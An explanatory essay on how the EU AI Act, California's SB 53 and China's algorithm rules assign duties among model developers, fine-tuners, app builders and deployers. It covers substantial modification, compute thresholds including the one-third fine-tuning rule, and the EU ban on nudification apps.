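# How the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's Algorithm Rules Choose What and Whom They Regulate

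## What it means for an AI law to choose a regulated unit

The regulated unit of an artificial intelligence (AI) law is the thing or person to which the law attaches its duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems and to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. California's SB 53 of 2025 applies to companies that train very large models. China's regulations on algorithms and AI-generated content apply to online services, some of which must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The choice of unit matters because several companies usually contribute to a single AI product, and each controls a different part of it.

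One example is a chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website that answers customers' questions about medicines. Four companies are involved in providing it. A developer trained the underlying language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, until it predicted the text well. A second company fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples (here, pharmacists' answers) to change how it responds. A third company built the app and wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that the app sends to the model before every conversation. It also connected a database of medicine leaflets, from which the app retrieves the relevant page for each question, and added a filter that blocks some answers before the customer sees them. The pharmacy chain pays for the app and offers it to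 the public.

Whether the fine-tuner started from an open or a closed model also matters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other companies send it their requests over the internet. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and alter a copy on their own machines, so the developer may know little about what became of the model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, suggest that governments wanting to track the use of open models should look to the companies that host them for download or run them for customers.

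Suppose the chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose. The error may come from the original training, the fine-tuning, a careless system prompt, an outdated leaflet or a filter that let the answer through. A lawmaker who wanted to prevent this could put a duty on any of the four companies, and each could plausibly blame one of the others.

### Four questions inside one choice

Choosing a regulated unit means settling four matters, and they come apart more easily than the single phrase suggests:

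- What fact brings the law into play? This is the trigger.
- Which legal person must comply and can be penalised? This is the duty-bearer.
- What must that person test, document, file or refrain from doing? This is the object of the duty.
- What event counts as a breach?

SB 53 uses the computation spent training a model to determine when the law applies, but places the duties on the model's developer. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The statute calls this person, usually a company, a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

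The duties apply to different things. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers the company's conduct as a whole. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. None of these violations requires that anyone be harmed, and a serious accident is not itself a violation, so a developer that followed its framework and reported the accident on time would owe no penalty under that provision. Smaller frontier developers must also publish model reports and report incidents,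 but the penalty provision covers only large developers. In the pharmacy example, SB 53 may well cover the company that trained the model, but it puts no duty on the pharmacy chain, however badly the chain runs its chatbot.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explicitly distinguishes a law's trigger from its substance. It describes a possible statute that is triggered by a property of a model but whose requirements cover the developer's wider activities, such as its internal governance or its defences against sabotage by staff. Its example is a law for any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, perhaps with a spending condition added. SB 53, which California enacted less than three months later, has much the same structure but uses revenue instead of spending. Calling SB 53 "model-based" or "company-based"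 therefore answers only one of the four questions.

The AI Act relies on a commercial event, whereas SB 53 relies on a training run. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Putting an AI system into service under its own name or trademark also counts. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. More than one company behind the pharmacy's chatbot can fall under these definitions, each with its own duties.

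SB 53's trigger depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to speed, in operations per second. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about 116 days. The AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities".

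Lawmakers like this measure because models have tended to become more capable as developers spend more compute on them, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also identify a weakness, which is that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is itself a proxy for risk. A law based on compute can therefore stop serving its purpose, for instance when better methods produce a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold.

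The trigger also limits what the duty can cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of making the model (where the report places compute), the model's test results, or the model's impact (such as its number of users). Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A law that applied above a certain number of users could therefore hardly regulate how the developer had chosen its training data, because the developer would learn that the law covered it long after making that choice.

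An international red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement between states would forbid outright. Its drafters still face the same four questions. They must decide what fact triggers the ban, whether it covers a model, a finished product or a company's conduct, who is responsible for a violation, and what event counts as one.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Duties often concern "the model" or "the system", and in the AI Act the difference matters because providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems have different duties. Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, treats models as essential components of systems but not as systems on their own. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which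 are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The conference version of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out that the Act doesn't define "AI model", even though it uses the term to define "general-purpose AI model".

The fuller version of that paper, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), proposes definitions meant to fill the gap for today's neural networks. It defines an AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture". Parameters are the weights and similar learned numbers, and architecture is the exact specification of the calculations that use them to turn an input into an output. An AI system consists of one or more such models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it,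 and the configuration that joins these to any other components.

To decide whether some element belongs to the model, they apply two tests. It must be a component of the system, and it must consist of trained parameters. Architecture is the one exception, which they let in because parameters cannot produce anything without it. Applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, the tests give these results:

| Element | Who supplied it | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
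|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | Fine-tuner | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | App builder | No | No |
| Retrieval database | App builder | No | No |
| Output filter | App builder | Only if it was built by training | In some cases |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Suppose one block of the model's weights is a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 16.8 million in all. The fine-tuner leaves W unchanged, trains two thin grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and adds their product to W, so the model calculates with W + BA. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The fine-tuner can store them as a separate file and may never alter the developer's weights. Sun and colleagues still count the adapter as part of the model, because it consists of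 trained parameters and has no use on its own.

They are less consistent about the system prompt, describing it in one place as an input and in another as a possible component of the system. Either way, it contains no trained parameters and is outside the model. The leaflets in the retrieval database are also outside the model, because they are data that the app looks up while running. By contrast, the text the developer used to train the model shaped its weights, so a dispute about that text is a dispute about the model.

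Output filters are hard to classify because some, such as lists of forbidden words, have no trained parameters, while others, such as small neural networks that recognise dangerous advice, have many. The paper's table therefore puts filters inside the model "in some cases", but its discussion of the AI Act treats them as system components. The paper's own rule for grouping trained parts could resolve this inconsistency. Under that rule, parts form a single model when they work together to produce one result and cannot do that job separately. A filter that can judge any text it receives therefore looks more like a second model within the same system than part of the first.

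Official texts do not agree on what "AI system" and "AI model" mean. Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" stood within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and included 37. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, mainly from the EU, the United States and China. The two searches together found 83 definitions of AI system and related terms, and 43 of AI model and related terms. These counts include some definitions twice because both searches found them, and the academic search covered only English. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that officials have written far more about systems than models, although newer laws also place duties on models.

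Most of the official definitions descend from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording shaped the AI Act's definition of a system. In the OECD's 2019 account, a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, and a separate element, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. The 2022 version merged the two under the name "AI model". Its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been, but its text still described a representation. By 2024 the OECD was using "model" for the representation, for the operational logic, and for nearly any function from inputs to outputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that these revisions blurred the boundary. This did little harm in the OECD's own work, where the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility". But the AI Act uses vocabulary inherited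 from the OECD to allocate responsibility.

SB 53 has the same confusion, with milder effects. Its definition of "artificial intelligence model", in AGORA's copy, begins with an "engineered or machine-based system" and continues in nearly the words that the AI Act uses for an AI *system*. Read alone, it could cover the pharmacy's whole app. This seems to matter little, because SB 53's duties fall on whoever carried out a sufficiently large training run, and adding a system prompt or a leaflet database doesn't make that run any larger. A loose definition causes more trouble when a law sets different duties for models and systems, as the AI Act does.

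One objection is that the narrow definition misses what makes a product safe or dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself. The wrong dose, for example, could come from a leaflet. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court held an app's developers responsible partly because of how they had altered the system prompt of someone else's model. Companies also use the word "model" loosely. OpenAI called its document on GPT-3 a "model card" but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters.

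Sun and colleagues accept most of this. They think a company that sells a model bundled with filters is still a model provider, whatever it calls the bundle, and that lawmakers should redraw the boundary if it stops matching real differences in control. The definitions do make it possible to tell what each company changed. The pharmacy's fine-tuner altered the model, while its app builder, leaving aside the filter, altered only the system. The definitions do not settle how large a change must be before the fine-tuner has made a new model and taken on a provider's duties. The amount of computation is an uncertain guide, because a brief fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards while a much longer one may change its behaviour little.

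## The EU AI Act on AI systems: providers, deployers and changes of role

Under the AI Act, a company's role in relation to an AI system depends largely on what the system is for, and not at all on the amount of computation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only AI systems, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

The central term is "intended purpose". Article 3, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The same software can therefore carry few duties as an office assistant but many as a tool for ranking job applicants.

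A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A provider may argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider cannot make this argument if the system profiles people, as tools that score applicants normally do.

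### What the vendor and the employer owe

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, uses the example of a retailer that buys software to screen job applications. (CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to.) The software ranks candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set profile of skills. The vendor is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and the retailer is the deployer because it uses the system. A retailer that built such a tool for itself and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

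The vendor's largest task comes before the first sale. In a conformity assessment, it must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For a hiring tool the vendor carries out this assessment itself. After that, the Act divides the work roughly as follows:

| Matter | Vendor (provider) | Retailer (deployer) |
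|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Data | Trains and tests the system on suitable data | Makes sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent staff to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Monitors performance, corrects faults, reports serious incidents | Monitors the system, reports risks, suspends use if necessary |
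| Disclosure | Registers the system in an EU database | Tells applicants and affected staff about the system |

A provider or deployer that fails in these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The provider's duties are much heavier, so a deployer has good reason to avoid becoming a provider by accident.

### How another company becomes the provider

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* gives three circumstances in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties:

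1. **It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.** A recruitment agency that resold the vendor's software under the agency's brand would become the provider without changing a line of code. The two companies may allocate the duties differently by contract.
2. **It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.** This could happen if the retailer rebuilt the screening tool to assess its existing employees.
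3. **It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.** In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat assistant and writes a template that feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system, although nobody has altered the assistant itself.

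The third route is the hardest to apply. Suppose the company gives the chat assistant to all its employees, and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has changed the system's purpose, and worries that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. CERRE's corporate members would benefit from a high threshold, but the case is hard to decide because the Act defines purpose by what a provider writes about its system, and employees who start using the assistant for a new task produce no such document. An employer that told its recruiters to rank candidates with the assistant would be much easier to classify as a provider.

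The original vendor's marketing also affects whether the third route applies. According to the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft of May 2026 says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote such uses. On that reading, an assistant advertised for recruitment would have been high-risk from the start, and the vendor would already owe the provider's duties. The third route would then not apply to the customer, because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before.

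The rule is even harder to apply to AI agents. An agent told to clear a manager's backlog might start ranking job applicants even though no one decided to use it for hiring. CERRE concludes that the third route suits such systems poorly because it is based on the assumption that someone deliberately changed the system's purpose.

### Which modifications are substantial

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service and "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

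In CERRE's main example, the retailer starts using the screening tool to choose employees for promotion. The retailer feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used for training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Promotion is a different use from recruitment, and both the new data and the video feature could change the system's accuracy or fairness. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated all these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

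Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the unmodified tool for every job it advertises, including senior ones. It might retrain the model each year on the past year's applications, which could shift the results for some demographic groups. Or it might use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, which can alter who gets an interview without changing the code or training data. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer one. The vendor would remain the provider, but it would have to assess the system again if the change were substantial.

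A change is not a substantial modification if the first assessment anticipated it. Under Article 43(4), the same applies to systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and documented them. A provider can therefore spend more on assessing a wide range of settings and retraining schedules at the start, which lowers the risk that its customers' later changes will count as substantial modifications. General chat assistants usually have no such assessment to compare a change with.

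After a substantial modification, the provider needs a new conformity assessment but may not have to repeat all of the old one. The Act's concept of substantial modification draws on EU product rules, and under the Commission's general guide to those rules, a manufacturer can keep the tests and documents for anything the modification doesn't affect.

The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "substantial modification" among the concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers. Article 3(23) does give the concept a structure, so the better objection is that it doesn't say how much compliance must be "affected". CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't qualify, and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

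Even with a threshold, treating each AI system separately would leave a problem. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alarms on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may work less well. The combination has become riskier, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

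### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider by any of the three routes, the original vendor is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". It presumably remains the provider of the copies that its other customers use unchanged. The original vendor must also help the new provider, and the rules on that help changed in 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the three routes in Article 25(1), but it amended paragraphs 2 and 4, which deal with cooperation between companies. The original text already required the first provider to share necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The amended paragraph 2 specifies that these include, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes,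 and targeted access for testing and validation.

A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This exception seems to help only vendors of systems that are not yet high-risk, such as the general chat assistant. The screening tool is already high-risk, so its vendor probably could not use the exception.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying a component to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the provider needs. The amended version adds "AI model" to the list of supplied items. It exempts tools and components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore owe an agreement to a company it does not know. The Omnibus also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable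 by the same fines as breaches of the other high-risk duties.

CERRE points out that a modifier appears to have no direct duty to tell the first provider about its modification, and a vendor with thousands of online customers may not discover it on its own. It is uncertain whether a vendor that has validly forbidden high-risk use under paragraph 2 can still owe assistance under paragraph 4.

### When the high-risk duties begin

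The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law, they begin on 2 August 2028. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so its rules on changes of role begin on the same dates. The retailer that rebuilds its screening tool today does not yet take on a high-risk provider's duties.

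The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. If one unit is sold before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

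### The grammar of the Article 5 bans

Article 5 bans some practices outright, and these bans do not depend on the dates when the high-risk rules start to apply. Most of them cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own system for its intended purpose. The provider usually performs these two acts, and the deployer uses the system.

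Whom a rule binds depends on the verbs it uses. Article 5 restricts only the use of live facial recognition by police in public places, so a company may still sell the equipment as a high-risk system. The ban on inferring people's emotions at work covers supply for that purpose as well as use, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The retailer's video feature could fall under this ban if it judged candidates by their apparent emotions.

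### The nudification ban

A newer ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, concerns "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Lawmakers agreed on it after an outcry over images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Because Grok is a general chatbot, a ban limited to systems built for undressing people would not have covered it.

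The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. Both apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but a new paragraph 1a narrows each of these.

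A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks the ban by supplying a general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and lets users produce the material foreseeably and repeatably without significant technical modification. In their recitals, the European Parliament and Council mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. They add that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

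For general systems, then, the ban works much like a safety duty. A provider without adequate safeguards can be in breach before anyone complains. If the safeguards were adequate, one fake nude does not prove a breach. The safeguards must also include correcting misuse that users report later, which fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of "placing on the market" as a *first* supply. If a provider launches with good filters and then ignores reports that users have found a way round them, it is unclear from the text which later act breaks the ban.

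A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating the forbidden material. It does not break the ban by producing such material accidentally, or by lawfully using a generator whose provider neglected its safeguards. Private individuals appear to fall outside the ban because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image may be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act binds the company behind the app.

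The word "system" leaves a further gap. Under Recital 97, an image model released for download as weights without an interface is a model, not a system. A company that builds an app around it supplies a system and is plainly covered, but it is doubtful whether the person who uploaded the weights is. If someone must first retrain a model to produce nudes, the original developer can also argue that this took "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether adding a ready-made adapter would count. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models.

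They also wanted it to cover "gateway" sites, which link to a nudification tool from a page about a named person. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That total includes search results whose images may have disappeared or never existed. Eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 had gateway pages about them. A gateway page advertises someone else's system, so its owner does not obviously place anything on the market.

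App stores and search engines are in a similar position. On the day the ban began, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of these apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent them under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Under the AI Act, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. Such guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

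A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge enforcement. Many such sites are small and operate from outside the EU, and although the ban covers foreign providers that supply the EU market, collecting fines from them may be difficult.

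## The EU AI Act on general-purpose models: when a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Its developer may supply the same weights to a bank, a hospital and a games studio. Lawmakers therefore wrote separate rules for models. They developed these rules in the final weeks of the negotiations, according to MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*.

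The second track exists largely because companies that build on a model depend on information that only its developer has. The pharmacy's app builder cannot judge how reliable the chatbot is on drug doses if it knows nothing about how the developer trained and tested the model. Hacker and Holweg also argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that one developer can usually fix a fault at its source more cheaply than a thousand customers can each work around it.

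The duties fall on the model's provider. A company can place a model on the EU market by selling access to it online, offering its weights for download or building it into an app.

### Two tiers of model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) say that a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

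The criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify as general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, because it does a single job. A model below the threshold still qualifies if it is broadly competent.

The 10^23 figure comes from Recital 98, which refers to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. For most of the language models, it used the standard approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. A model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens comes to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Another model has more than twice as many parameters, 3.8 billion, but falls just short of 10^23, at 7.5 × 10^22,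 because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

The Commission's draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its example models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. Hacker and Holweg objected that the draft treated models that only write code as too narrow to count, although code runs in hospitals, banks and weapons. The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and no longer list coding models as examples of narrow models.

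The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which can be before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but not that good safeguards take it out of the tier, because the Commission regards safeguards as something providers in that tier must have anyway.

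Articles 53 and 55 contain the main duties:

| Article | Duty | Which providers |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Keep technical documentation for the authorities | All, with an open-source exemption |
| 53 | Give information to companies that build systems on the model | All, with an open-source exemption |
| 53 | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All |
| 53 | Publish a summary of the training content | All |
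| 55 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk only |
| 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Systemic risk only |
| 55 | Track and report serious incidents | Systemic risk only |
| 55 | Protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack | Systemic risk only |

The open-source exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying, so a "non-commercial use only" licence doesn't qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Providers in either tier can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or by other means.

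Article 53 mostly requires a company that becomes a model's provider to document the model and share information about it. Article 55 adds a duty to look for dangerous behaviour and address it, but only for providers of systemic-risk models.

### The gap that Recital 97 leaves

Recital 97 states that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. Article 25's rules on changes of role cover high-risk systems, not models. Recital 109 adds that, after a modification, a provider's obligations should extend only to the modification, but it doesn't make clear who that provider is.

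Hacker and Holweg set out two readings of Recital 109. Under the first, it only limits the original developer's duties when that developer updates its own model. Under the second, a different company that modifies the model can become a provider. They prefer the second, partly because the original developer often won't know about the modification. Their example is an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If only original developers could be providers, nobody would have to assess the resulting "hate bot", because the organisation would have no duties under Article 55 and the original developer would not have made the change.

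Treating every modification as a new model would also be unattractive, because a firm that trained a small adapter over a weekend and sold it would owe a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Some line is necessary, but *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

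### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier, meaning a company that is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

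Suppose the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training compute is then 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the fine-tuner trains all the weights on 150 million tokens of pharmacists' answers, it uses about 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP. It would need more than 33,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

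The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. For ordinary training on text, a modifier therefore crosses the threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, or more than 5 trillion in this example. The Commission chose a relative threshold because running the same dataset through a larger model takes more compute, so a fixed number of operations would have treated modifiers differently depending on the size of the model they started from.

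Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which depends on the original model's tier:

- **The original model has systemic risk.** The threshold is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a company runs 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of their capacity. Together they perform 8 × 10^17 operations per second. After 30 days the company has used about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and is below the threshold. After 60 days it has used about 4.1 × 10^24 and is above it.
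- **The original model is an ordinary general-purpose model.** The threshold is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a further trillion tokens uses 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and becomes a provider. If it stopped at half a trillion tokens, it would not.

These fallback figures are strict because most models in each tier used more compute than the tier's minimum. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third of the actual training compute is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the fallback. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

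Measurement adds some uncertainty because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates its modification at 30% of the original compute might have used 39%. The compute it must count also depends on the model's tier. For an ordinary model, the company counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, the total also includes computation used for things like generating private synthetic training data, even samples the company later discarded.

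A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model on the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the provider.

### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". In its published answers about the guidelines, it says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

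The guidelines also give a more technical justification. A modification of this size probably involves a lot of new data, which makes the copyright and data-summary duties worthwhile. If the original model has systemic risk, its developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change that risk. This implies that the original developer can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and account for them in its own risk assessment under Article 55.

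That assumption is questionable. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. A developer can at least try some likely modifications before release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) includes among its policy options a requirement for original developers to test whether modifications could make their models more dangerous. Other options would have them restrict what customers may modify, or vet customers first. Restrictions and vetting are feasible for a developer that fine-tunes a closed model on its customers' behalf, but they are of little use once anyone can download the weights.

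### The original developer's later training

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Anything the original provider does to the model after that, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

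Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pre-training may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which is two thirds of the compute used for the rest. When OpenAI does this to its own model, it does not create a new model. But if an unrelated company had taken the pre-trained weights and done the same training, it would have been well over the threshold.

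The draft guidelines also applied the one-third figure to the original developer, to distinguish a new model from a new version. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final version applies it only to downstream companies. The original developer must still keep its documentation current as it updates the model and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess and mitigate risks throughout its lifecycle. One continuing duty may well be better than having to decide whether each update creates a new model.

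The asymmetry also affects deadlines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission extends this grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. The model's original developer could therefore retrain it heavily in 2026 and still have until August 2027. A downstream company that did the same amount of training on the same model would become the provider of a newly released model, and would apparently have to comply immediately.

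Whether a company counts as downstream can be uncertain. Many developers of closed models will fine-tune a model on examples that a customer uploads, so the customer supplies the data but never holds the weights. The Commission says only that control over the weights may be an important factor and that each case needs its own assessment.

### What the modifier owes

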